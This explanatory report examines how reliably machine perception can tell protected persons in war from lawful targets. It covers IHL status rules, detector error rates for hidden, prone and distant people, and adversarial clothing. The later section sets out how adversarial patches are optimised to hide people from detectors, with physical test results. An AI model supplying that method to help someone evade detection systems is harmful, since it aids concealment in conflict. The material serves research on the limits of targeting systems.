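# How reliably machine perception can distinguish protected persons in war under adversarial conditions

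## What would a machine have to recognise, and how would it try?

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, allows each side in an armed conflict to attack the other's fighters and forbids direct attacks on nearly everyone else. Machine perception is the use of sensors and computer models to work out what a scene contains. Armed forces were already using it by 2019 to identify objects in drone video, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with promoting IHL. When those objects are people, the software has a part in sorting those whom the law protects from those whom it does not.

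The stakes are highest with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears) and the guns that defend ships against missiles as existing examples. Apart from mines, militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, so the problem of recognising people rarely arises, but it would arise immediately if they used the weapons against people. For the final session of a UN expert group on these weapons, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended that a treaty prohibit systems that target humans directly. The problem is milder when software only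 labels people on a screen and a soldier decides whether to fire, but a soldier who trusts a wrong label can still kill the wrong person.

### Whom the law protects

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it accepts a duty to distinguish under customary law, the unwritten law that arises from state practice.

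"Protected person" here means anyone whom IHL forbids attacking directly: civilians taking no part in the fighting, medical and religious personnel, and fighters who have surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated.

The law defines civilians by exclusion. In a war between states, a civilian is anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a *levée en masse*, the rare case of inhabitants who take up arms spontaneously against an invader. In a civil war, members of organised armed groups are also not civilians if their continuing role is to fight. Civilians therefore have no defining visible mark that a camera could detect. Uniforms help identify combatants, since the Protocol obliges them to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, or at least to carry their arms openly where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible. But a fighter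 who breaks this rule does not become a civilian, so jeans and a T-shirt are evidence of civilian status but not proof of it.

Civilians can also lose their protection, for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaties never define the phrase. The fullest attempt is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance from 2009 that followed five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts, not all of whom agreed with the result. Under it, an act has to pass three tests together:

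- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The design of the act is to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

A camera can supply some evidence of harm, less of causation, and very little of the purpose of the act. The ICRC's position paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Video of the theft could be identical whether the thief wants to sell the weapons or is taking them to the enemy, but in the first case the thief remains protected, and in the second the thief is a lawful target until the participation ends.

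Protection can also change over time. On the ICRC's reading, civilians who participate directly in hostilities lose protection while they prepare the act, travel to the place, carry it out and return, and then regain it in full. Members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function lose protection for as long as they keep that role, even when they are not fighting. Experts at the ICRC's meetings pointed out that troops responding to an attack often lack intelligence about who someone is and have to go by conduct, whereas a planned operation can rely on solid information about a person's function in the group. A perception system with only its own camera also lacks that intelligence and has to rely on conduct.

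### Out of the fight

Enemy soldiers gain protection when they become *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, this happens when they are in the power of an adverse party, as prisoners are, when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left them unable to defend themselves.

Under all three grounds, the person is protected only if they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service on international crimes, relies on a commentary by Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf to define a "hostile act" as one which shows that the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. A wounded soldier who keeps firing is therefore a lawful target, but one who crawls towards the enemy's line to surrender and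 get treatment is not.

Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker who failed to notice a person's condition therefore has no excuse if the circumstances made it plain, but the rule does not cover a soldier whose condition nobody could have known. The drafters in 1977 had a human observer in mind, and the article does not settle how the test applies to a sensor. If the standard is what a soldier on the spot would have noticed, a weapon with a coarse thermal camera could fail to meet it even when working as designed. Judging the weapon by what its own sensor could register would have the strange result that fitting a worse sensor reduced the attacker's duty.

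Article 42 forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but does not extend this protection to airborne troops. An image alone may not be enough to tell them apart, because both are people under parachutes and the difference is why they jumped.

### What to do in doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The ICRC's guidance extends this presumption to doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities and whether someone belongs to an armed group. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

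States and lawyers dispute how much doubt triggers the rule. From 2015 the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians. In its 2023 revision, the department reversed this position and told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, criticise the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). They note that the Protocol's drafters deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons because they wanted a rule that a soldier could follow without legal training. On their reading, the rule applies only when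 there are mixed indications about a target, so soldiers need not start by assuming that everyone in view is a civilian. Britain reads the rule even more narrowly, applying it only to "substantial doubt".

The ICRC's guidance calls for more caution than that, but it also rejects the standard of a criminal trial. It requires as much certainty as one can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to either side. Nobody in this debate specifies a percentage, but software that decides whether to fire needs one, or something that works like one. Whoever sets it is therefore putting a number on a rule that lawyers have left unquantified.

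The doubt rule concerns civilians. The ICRC's guidance starts from the opposite position for members of armed forces, who are generally legitimate targets unless they surrender or are otherwise out of the fight. For each group, the general rule holds until an exception is established. A system that wrongly labels a farmer as a soldier therefore replaces a default of protection with a default of attack, and the farmer's safety then depends on the system recognising a surrender.

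### From light to a label

Suppose that a small drone passes over a village road at dusk. A man kneels by a wall with something long and thin slung across his back. Another person lies next to him, half behind the wall. (The scene and its numbers are invented.)

The camera turns light into a grid of pixels, each a set of numbers for colour and brightness. A thermal camera would record heat in the same way, and a radar would record reflected radio waves. From the drone's height, the kneeling man may be only a few dozen pixels tall.

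A person detector then processes the grid. This model marks where people are, usually by drawing boxes, and developers train it on many images in which human annotators have already drawn the boxes. It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the kneeling man gets 0.91 and the person on the ground gets 0.34.

Further models analyse what is inside the boxes. One estimates the position of the head and limbs. Another labels clothing and objects, and gives the long thin object a score of 0.72 for "rifle". A tracker links the boxes from one video frame to the next. This allows behaviour classification, which labels what a person is doing over a second or two, such as "kneeling", "hands raised" or "lying still". Newer models that handle images and text together can combine several of these steps and describe the scene in a sentence, but they still use only the same pixels.

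Confidence scores are often not true probabilities, though they look like them. A score of 0.72 for "rifle" means that 72 in 100 objects given that score are rifles only if the developers have calibrated the scores and the objects in the village resemble those in the calibration data.

The designer sets a threshold to turn these scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5 for people, the system keeps the kneeling man as a detection but discards the person on the ground, so every later step proceeds as if nobody were lying there.

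The last element before the use of force is the target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. In the invented case, the profile might be a person whose hands are not raised and who has an object that scores above 0.7 for "rifle". The kneeling man matches this profile, but he may be a fighter or a farmer with a spade who has stopped to help a neighbour.

Target profiles are older than machine learning. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) describes a process in which a system senses, analyses and applies force without human engagement, and an anti-personnel mine with a pressure plate already fits that description. The British weapons-policy organisation Article 36 (2019) observes that existing systems rely on proxies for the intended target, such as weight, heat-shape, acoustic signature or radar profile. Its podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* calls the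 profile a simplification of reality. For a warship the simplification matters little, because few other things have a similar radar profile. For people the proxies would be contours, features and gestures, which fighters share with everyone else. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

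The ICRC's technical report warns that such models can learn to associate an object with its usual surroundings. A classifier whose training images show cats on chairs may find cats only when they are on chairs, or may label a picture of an empty chair "cat". Vision models have improved enormously since 2019, and a current model would be unlikely to make that mistake. But if most of the riflemen in a training set stand in scrubland, scrubland can still raise the score for "rifle".

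### Counting the errors

Imagine testing the person detector on 1,000 patches of video, 100 of which contain a person. The numbers are again invented.

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present (100) | 80 found | 20 missed |
| Nobody present (900) | 40 false alarms | 860 correct |

Recall is the share of the people present whom the detector finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of empty patches in which the detector reports a person, here 40 out of 900, or about 4%. Precision and the false alarm rate can give very different impressions of the same detector, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of patches that contain a person.

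Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the designer raises it, the detector might find only 60 of the 100 people but give only 10 false alarms. Precision would rise to 86%, but the miss rate would double to 40%. The ICRC's report describes both kinds of error in self-driving cars. Some braked hard for hazards that did not exist, and in 2018 one failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road and killed her. A single "accuracy" figure does not distinguish between these errors. The detector in the table is right on 940 of 1,000 patches, but a detector that never reported anybody would still be right on 900.

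The same table works for any yes-or-no label, but the consequences of a false alarm depend on the label. A false alarm about whether anybody is there may lead only to an unnecessary second look, whereas a false alarm about whether someone is a lawful target is a wrongful engagement, because the system has classified a protected person as a lawful target.

Failing to detect a person can still put that person in danger. A weapon does not fire at someone its detector has not found, so a fighter alone in a field escapes if the detector misses him. But if the system strikes a man kneeling in a village, the blast may also reach an undetected person lying beside a wall nearby. IHL forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An estimate of that harm that leaves out the undetected person is too low, which makes the strike look more acceptable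 than it is.

A designer can have the model decline to classify a person when it is unsure, with no attack following, which is a reasonable way to implement the doubt rule. But this protects only people the system has already detected. The system can also miss something after it has detected a person. If the target profile excludes people with raised hands and the model fails to register a raised hand, that miss results in a wrongful attack.

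### Four tasks

"Recognising a protected person" bundles together four tasks, and they get harder in a particular way.

Finding a person is the easiest task to define. A person is either present or not, and an annotator with a good enough image can record the right answer. Developers can then use these labels to train a system, and testers can use them to score it.

Reading posture and objects is harder, because limbs are smaller than bodies and a spade resembles a rifle at 20 pixels. There is still a right answer, which someone with a better view could give. The ICRC's position paper describes a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements may look similar in sensor data, though a sharper camera or another half second of video might separate the two.

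Inferring legal status is a different problem because the image may not contain the answer. A person's status depends on their group membership, their purpose, and what happened before the image was taken. The ICRC goes further and holds that such judgements cannot be reduced to values coded into a target profile.

To notice that a person's status has changed, a machine has to keep repeating the other three tasks until the moment of impact. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering, and can become a lawful target again by reaching for a weapon. If a tracker loses a man behind a wall and gives him the same label when he reappears four seconds later, that label is right only if his status didn't change in between. With autonomous weapons, the time between assessment and strike can be much longer. The ICRC argues that the human user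 has to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating the weapon, before anyone knows who will trigger one.

A system must get all four tasks right to do the whole job. If it got each one right 95% of the time and the failures were independent, it would get all four right about 81% of the time. The failures are probably not independent, because dusk and smoke make every task harder at once, and that would make the combined rate somewhat higher than 81%. The combined rate could never exceed the rate for the weakest task. Good results on finding people, the task for which test data are easiest to collect, therefore set an upper limit on overall performance but don't show how far below that limit a system falls.

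### What goes wrong in war

Perception systems fail for many reasons. Four of them bear most on protected persons.

Occlusion is the most ordinary difficulty. An object, another person or their own body hides part of a person from the sensor. This can be unintentional, since casualties often end up in ditches and rubble, but people under fire also tend to take cover.

Deception is an enemy's attempt to mislead any observer, human or machine. IHL permits much of it, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status, such as by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Each fake surrender makes raised hands weaker evidence of a real one, and a designer who responds by giving raised hands less weight puts soldiers who are sincerely surrendering at greater risk.

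Spoofing feeds a sensor or model false signals so that it detects something that isn't there or misses something that is. These signals need not fool a human. One tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or worn pattern computed to make a model err. The ICRC's technical report describes a 3-D printed turtle, made by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that an image classifier labelled a rifle. The report adds that such a pattern has to keep working when it is rotated or seen from different distances, and that a pattern that fools one model may not fool others.

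Demographic shift can occur without an adversary. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. In demographic shift, the people differ in skin colour, age, build, dress, or the way they carry loads. The problem can lie in the labels as well as the images. Brehm's note for Article 36 cites criticism of "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose identities the attackers did not know but whose characteristics they associated with terrorism. Critics argued that the categories behind those strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". Humans took part in all of those decisions, and a model trained on the records would learn to repeat them.

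## How often does a detector miss people who are hidden, distant or lying down?

Detectors are good at finding people who stand upright in daylight near the camera. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector's results on KITTI, a standard set of recordings from a car in which nobody was trying to fool the software. Among the 709 pedestrians in the test portion, the detector missed 3% of those who were visible and 27% of those who were largely hidden. The largely hidden pedestrians were only slightly farther away, at 17 metres on average compared with 13 for the visible ones.

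### What the detector has to work with

Doubling the distance to a person halves their height in the image and leaves a quarter of the pixels. Laser scanners also record fewer points on people farther away. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk, 2026) reports an average of 135 laser points on a person 5 to 10 metres away, but only 9 at 25 to 30 metres. In a drone image from *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), a person takes up 23 by 26 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide, or about 0.03% of its area.

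A steep camera angle changes which parts of the body are visible. From directly above, a standing man's body hides his legs, and if each pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground, he is about 12 pixels across the shoulders. When he lies down, he is about 40 pixels long. A lying person therefore covers more pixels from overhead than a standing one, so if the detector still misses him, the cause is something other than his size in the image.

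Occlusion hides part of a person's outline. Darkness weakens the signal relative to the camera's noise, and smoke, dust and camouflage reduce the contrast between a person and the background. An unusual posture doesn't degrade the image, but it gives the person a shape that the model has rarely seen. *Archangel* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 84.5% of people are standing in COCO, the photo collection on which developers first train many detectors.

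Software can also discard detail that the camera captured. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed a person in red walking on bright gravel from 117 metres up and ran YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on the video. When they shrank each frame to 640 pixels wide, the walker was among the detector's top 16 candidates in 2% of 109 samples. When they cut the same frames into 24 full-resolution tiles, this rose to 92%, but processing took 24 times as much computation. At a height of 9 metres, the tiled version had the walker among its top candidates in only 4% of 52 samples, probably because people in the training photographs never appeared that large.

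### Pedestrians behind things

A detector's miss rate depends on how many false alarms its users will tolerate, so researchers usually report a summary called the log-average miss rate (LAMR). They set the threshold at nine levels, from one that gives a false alarm per 100 images to one that gives a false alarm per image. They then take the geometric mean of the nine miss rates (MR):

LAMR = exp[(ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9]

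With only two levels, and miss rates of 40% and 10%, the LAMR would be 20%. The LAMR is convenient for ranking detectors, but a system in use has one threshold, and its miss rate there can be well above or below the LAMR.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke et al., 2025) lists scores for detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes. The usual headline score covers only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The detectors' log-average miss rate (LAMR) ranged from 8.7% to 11.0% on those people and from 32.6% to 53.3% on people less than 65% visible. F2DNet had the best score in both groups, but its LAMR was almost four times as high on the less visible people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports gains concentrated on partly visible pedestrians, but the KITTI figures suggest that the gap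 was still large in 2026.

Detectors can also miss people who overlap each other. They tend to draw several boxes around the same person, so a clean-up step deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. If two people are close together, this step can remove one of them from the output. A medic carrying a casualty could therefore appear as one person.

### Which parts of the body matter

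The most detailed evidence on posture comes from *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors: five specialist pedestrian models, two general-purpose YOLOv12 models, and a YOLOv12 model with extra training on pedestrians. The test images came from EuroCity Persons Dense Pose (ECP-DP), a dataset recorded from vehicles in 31 European cities. Its annotations mark 17 points on each pedestrian's body, such as the left knee, and record which points are hidden and which way the person faces. The study used all 194,909 pedestrians with these annotations whose bounding boxes were taller than 60 pixels.

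The researchers turned the annotations into labels by fixed rules:

- **Legs** are "aligned" if neither knee bends by more than 12 degrees and the legs are close together or roughly parallel. For the legs to count as close together, the lines from hip to ankle must form an angle of at most 10 degrees. Aligned legs usually mean that someone is standing still, and other positions usually mean walking.
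- **Elbows** are "bent" if at least one of them turns 90 degrees or more away from straight.
- **Orientation** is "front" within 60 degrees of facing the vehicle, "back" within 60 degrees of facing directly away, and "lateral" otherwise.
- **A joint** is "hidden" if an object, another pedestrian or the person's own body covers it.

A detection counted if its box matched the true box closely enough, meaning that the area the boxes shared was at least half of the area they covered together. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The study reports gaps between groups, and combining these with the group sizes gives approximate miss rates for each one:

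| Group | Share of pedestrians | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs apart or bent | 61.1% | 19.8% |
| Legs aligned | 38.9% | 26.6% |
| Elbow bent | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Elbows straight | 74.7% | 23.7% |
| Seen from the back | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Seen from the front | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | 25.5% |

Rarity in the data cannot fully explain this. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in ECP-DP, yet the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often, possibly because a person with straight limbs looks more like a post.

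Hidden joints mattered more than any of these postures. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body (hip, knee or ankle) was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. An average joint is hidden in 39% of pedestrians, so the lower-body gap corresponds very roughly to a miss rate of 14% when the joint is visible and 35% when it is hidden. The gap reflects more than one hidden joint, because someone whose knees are behind a parked car usually has hidden ankles too. But it suggests that people who show only their head and shoulders, as they might behind rubble or in a trench, are among the hardest to find.

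To check whether the hidden or motionless pedestrians were simply smaller in the image, the researchers repeated the analysis on pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for legs, elbows and orientation changed by at most 1.4 points. The results for hidden joints also held. This is a coarse control, since people above 110 pixels still vary a lot in size, but it makes it unlikely that size explains the whole effect.

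The choice of detector made a larger difference than posture. At the 0.25 threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of pedestrians and MGAN missed 41.9%. Some of this difference may only reflect how each model scales its confidence scores, and the study did not compare their false alarms. Even Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was about 6 points higher for people with a hidden lower-body joint, which implies that it missed them roughly three times as often as people whose joint was visible.

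### Lying and kneeling

ECP-DP has no label for people lying down. For *Archangel*, the US Army Research Laboratory flew a drone in circles at heights of 15 to 50 metres around people in civilian clothes who stood, knelt or lay prone. Shen and colleagues tested models trained on COCO on about 4,100 frames of this video and found that they did much better on standing people than on prone ones. Extra training on mannequins and computer-generated figures improved accuracy on prone people. Removing only the prone figures from the computer-generated set sharply reduced that accuracy, while removing the standing or kneeling figures made little difference.

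Kramer and colleagues ran a similar test at 5 to 30 metres with colour, thermal and laser data. Their dataset contains about 52,000 boxes around people, and they trained each of ten detectors twice, with and without people lying down in the training data. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds. Without people lying down in the training data, every detector scored 0.3 or less on them. Yet the best detector's overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4, so this failure is easy to miss from the overall score alone.

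These near-zero scores probably overstate how often the detectors missed people entirely. A detection counted only if its three-dimensional box fitted the person well, so a detector that drew an upright box over someone lying down would get no credit, even though it had detected something there. But people lying down remained difficult to detect even when the training data included them. The best score for people lying down was 23.8, compared with 71.0 for people walking.

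Kneeling people are both smaller in the image and rarer in the data. To separate the two effects, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, rendered simulated construction scenes with the same figures standing and then in poses from real sites, such as kneeling and bending. For 130 figures with little overlap, changing the pose lowered the share detected by 29 percentage points. The gap was still 18 points after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same box height as the posed ones, so height alone didn't explain the detector's errors. These numbers may not apply to a stronger model, because the researchers used a small COCO-trained detector that they had adapted to construction sites with only 200 images.

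The same study shows how an automatic pipeline removed many such people from training data by discarding images in which its estimate of the body's position was uncertain. By four different checks, it kept kneeling and bending workers at between a quarter and two-thirds of the rate for other people. They made up only about 2% of the remaining data.

There is good evidence that the right training data can fix much of this, at least in easy settings. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a detector given extra training that included indoor scenes of people lying or sitting on the floor. In 237 test images showing 360 people, it found 96% of the people in abnormal poses and 98% of the rest. A detector can therefore find people who are lying down, but an army would still need comparable data for casualties in ditches and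 rubble, taken from the heights at which its drones fly.

### People seen from drones

HERIDAL, a set of high-altitude photographs of people in wild terrain, is a standard test for search drones. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) found that three detectors located 75% to 79% of the 337 people in HERIDAL's official test images. Venkat and Anjali found that YOLO11n located only 45% of 3,091 people when all the test locations were new to it. The two studies used different detectors, and their tests also differed in strictness. In the copy of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images until they removed the duplicates. With a threshold set to give one false alarm per two images at a familiar location, YOLO11n gave almost one per image at the new locations. When a second model on a ground computer rescored the 16 best candidates,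 the share of people found rose to 54%.

Their most relevant result for protected persons comes from their smallest experiment. They filmed one person in ordinary earth-toned clothes keeping still while lying in the open from 117 metres, sitting by a tree from 90 metres, and half under branches from 60 metres. Across 159 samples, the best version of YOLO11n included this person among its top 16 candidate detections between 0% and 7.5% of the time, depending on the scene. When the same person wore a bright vest, this rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but at most 33% at 117 metres. We can't tell which factor mattered most, because the experiment used one person at one site and changed height, pose and cover together.

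Venkat and Anjali describe a similar result from a real search. Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy took a detector that had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL dataset and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

A different method has done far better under trees. In 17 field experiments by David Schedl, Indrajit Kurmi and Oliver Bimber, a drone combined thermal images from many points along its path to remove the foliage from view, and found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. It flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre per second, and the people had to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. A rescue team can often meet those conditions, but a drone flying that low and slowly over a battlefield would be an easy target.

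### Darkness, smoke and camouflage

Vinaykumar and Kamasani digitally altered the HERIDAL images to measure the effect of bad conditions, along with 862 images from SARD, a set of lower-altitude drone images with 1,097 people. In the densest simulated smoke, the three detectors found 15% to 41% of people on HERIDAL and 30% to 39% on SARD. In dust, they found only 5% to 16% across both sets. When the researchers cut the light to about 1/22 of its original level, which they compare to dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone in either set.

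Some of that information was still in the images. After further training on moderately darkened SARD pictures, the detectors found 6% to 19% of people at the darkest level. The gain did not transfer to 300 real night-time drone images, where one detector found 2 of 759 people before this training and 4 afterwards. These were city scenes unlike the ones it had trained on, so darkness may account for only part of the failure. An operator would get no warning in any of these cases, because a detector that misses everyone in a frame gives the same empty output as it does when nobody is there.

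Thermal cameras help detectors find people in the dark, but the detectors still miss many. On HIT-UAV, a set of high-altitude thermal drone images with 12,312 labelled people, Venkat and Anjali found that YOLO11n detected 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm every seven frames. A person can also show little heat contrast while plainly visible in an ordinary image. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) cites work showing that detectors which combine ordinary and thermal images struggle with people in heat-insulating jackets, because the models rely too heavily on the thermal image.

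There is little evidence on how often detectors miss camouflaged people. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure this, and benchmarks such as *CAMotion* (2026) use animals instead. Research on camouflaged objects shows a severe trade-off between finding objects and avoiding false reports. *CFCamo* (2026) tested models for both on 250 pairs of images. A model trained mostly to detect found 90% of the objects, but when the object was absent it correctly declined to report one only 49% of the time. With balanced training, the figures were 70% and 87%. A model trained mostly to abstain declined correctly every time but found only 16% of the objects.

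### From the road to the battlefield

Detectors will miss people in war for the same reasons, since distance, cover and smoke take away the same information from any camera, and a model trained on few images of people lying down will have trouble detecting them anywhere. The percentages don't apply to war, though, because a car's camera sees pedestrians from the side, at close range, on streets where people mostly stand or walk. A person hidden behind a van often comes into view a second later, while soldiers and civilians under fire stay behind cover, and a drone may see them only from above.

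Some differences favour the military. Its drones can carry better cameras, zoom in, or circle for a second look. Many of the detectors in these tests were also small models chosen to run on cheap onboard computers, and Shen and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate at detecting people in every posture. But cheap attack drones have the same limits on weight and power as rescue drones, so small models are still relevant to war.

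More seriously, the tests leave out some of the people IHL protects, who are often crouching, prone, half buried or in someone else's arms. The main CityPersons score excludes anyone less than 65% visible. *Archangel* labels people as standing, kneeling or prone, and *TriSAR-3D* labels them as standing, sitting, walking or lying, so neither has a category for someone being carried. *TriSAR-3D* includes people partly buried by debris, but its test excludes anyone at least half covered by a closer person, which would remove many casualties on a stretcher or a comrade's back.

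## Can someone deliberately fool the detector?

Yes, an attacker can fool a detector at close range if they know which detector it is. In the strongest physical tests of 2025 and 2026, people in specially designed clothes went undetected in about 60% to 96% of images, at distances of up to 15 metres. The evidence is much more limited for detectors the attacker has never seen and for cameras looking down from a drone.

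Nearly all of this research is about hiding. An adversary might instead disguise a fighter as someone the law protects, or make protected people look like lawful targets, and these tactics matter more to protected persons. Researchers often group all of this under "attacks on detectors", but a pattern that makes a camera miss a fighter doesn't make him look like a civilian.

### How a pattern can hide a person

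Adversarial patches work because a detector computes its confidence scores by arithmetic on the pixels. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how the score would change if one spot on a shirt became slightly darker or redder. Software makes many such changes, each in the direction that lowers the score. The resulting pattern can hide a whole person without covering them, because it only has to push the score for the box around them below the detector's threshold.

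A pattern tuned to a single photograph would probably fail as soon as the wearer turned round. Designers therefore average over the conditions they expect. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, use a typical objective. In simplified form, it is to find the pattern p that minimises

E[ max c(x, p, t) ] + λ · V(p)

- **x** is a photograph of a person, and **t** is a random change in size, rotation, brightness or contrast, which stands in for different distances, angles and light.
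- **c(x, p, t)** is the detector's confidence that a given box contains a person, once software has pasted the pattern into the photograph and applied the change.
- **max** picks the box with the highest confidence, since one surviving box is enough to give the person away.
- **E** is the average over many photographs and many random changes.
- **V(p)** measures how abruptly neighbouring colours differ. Printers and cameras blur fine detail, so a smoother pattern survives them better. The weight **λ** sets how much smoothness counts against hiding.

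Because the objective is an average, an attack can score well and still fail from some angles. If the detector's confidence is 0.1 from three directions and 0.9 from a fourth, the average is only 0.3, but a camera in the fourth direction still finds the person.

Some designs also attack other parts of the detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds one term that pushes the predicted box away from the person and another that interferes with the step that deletes overlapping boxes.

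### From a sheet of card to a full outfit

In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé made the first patch that hid people from a detector. It was a printed picture that a person held in front of their body, and it had to face the camera to work. A T-shirt version in 2020 had the same weakness. In 2022, another group repeated a pattern across whole garments so that some of it would be visible from any side. In 2023, designers produced patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage.

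The area a pattern covers matters a great deal. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the main designs in simulation against YOLOv5, a common detector. The 2019 patch hid the simulated person in 12.6% of images, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. Repeating the patch over all of the clothing raised the figure to 62.1%, and the paper's own camouflage reached 97.5%. Armed forces are interested in this work. Wang is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and the US Air Force's research office funded Bagley and colleagues.

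Simulations overstate how well adversarial clothing works, because real fabric creases and printed colours shift. Three sets of physical tests give the best idea of what works outside simulation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two people turning in circles in a printed shirt and trousers. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, filmed five volunteers with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at once, from morning to nightfall, and tested 5,220 pairs of images. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made clothes that look ordinary to the eye but disrupt the thermal image.

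| Test | Distance and angle | Detector | Missed in designed clothes | Missed in comparison clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary camera | 4 m, all round | Faster R-CNN | 96% | none reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, ordinary and thermal cameras | 2–15 m, all round | Five detectors | 61–79% | 9–20% (ordinary clothes) |
| Zhu and colleagues, thermal camera | Indoors and outdoors | YOLOv9 | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors | 27% and 23% (same material, placed at random) |

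In the test with both cameras, the clothes hid the simulated wearer 99.6% of the time and real people 71% of the time on average. That is still a large effect, since the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes far less often.

We can't tell from a per-image miss rate whether a fighter could cross a field unseen. If a detector missed a fighter in 71% of images and each image were independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten images in a row would be about 3%. The true chance is higher because consecutive images are not independent. A fighter who faces the camera, for example, keeps facing it for a while. Even so, the detector would normally detect the fighter in some images, and a tracker that stores information from earlier frames could use those detections.

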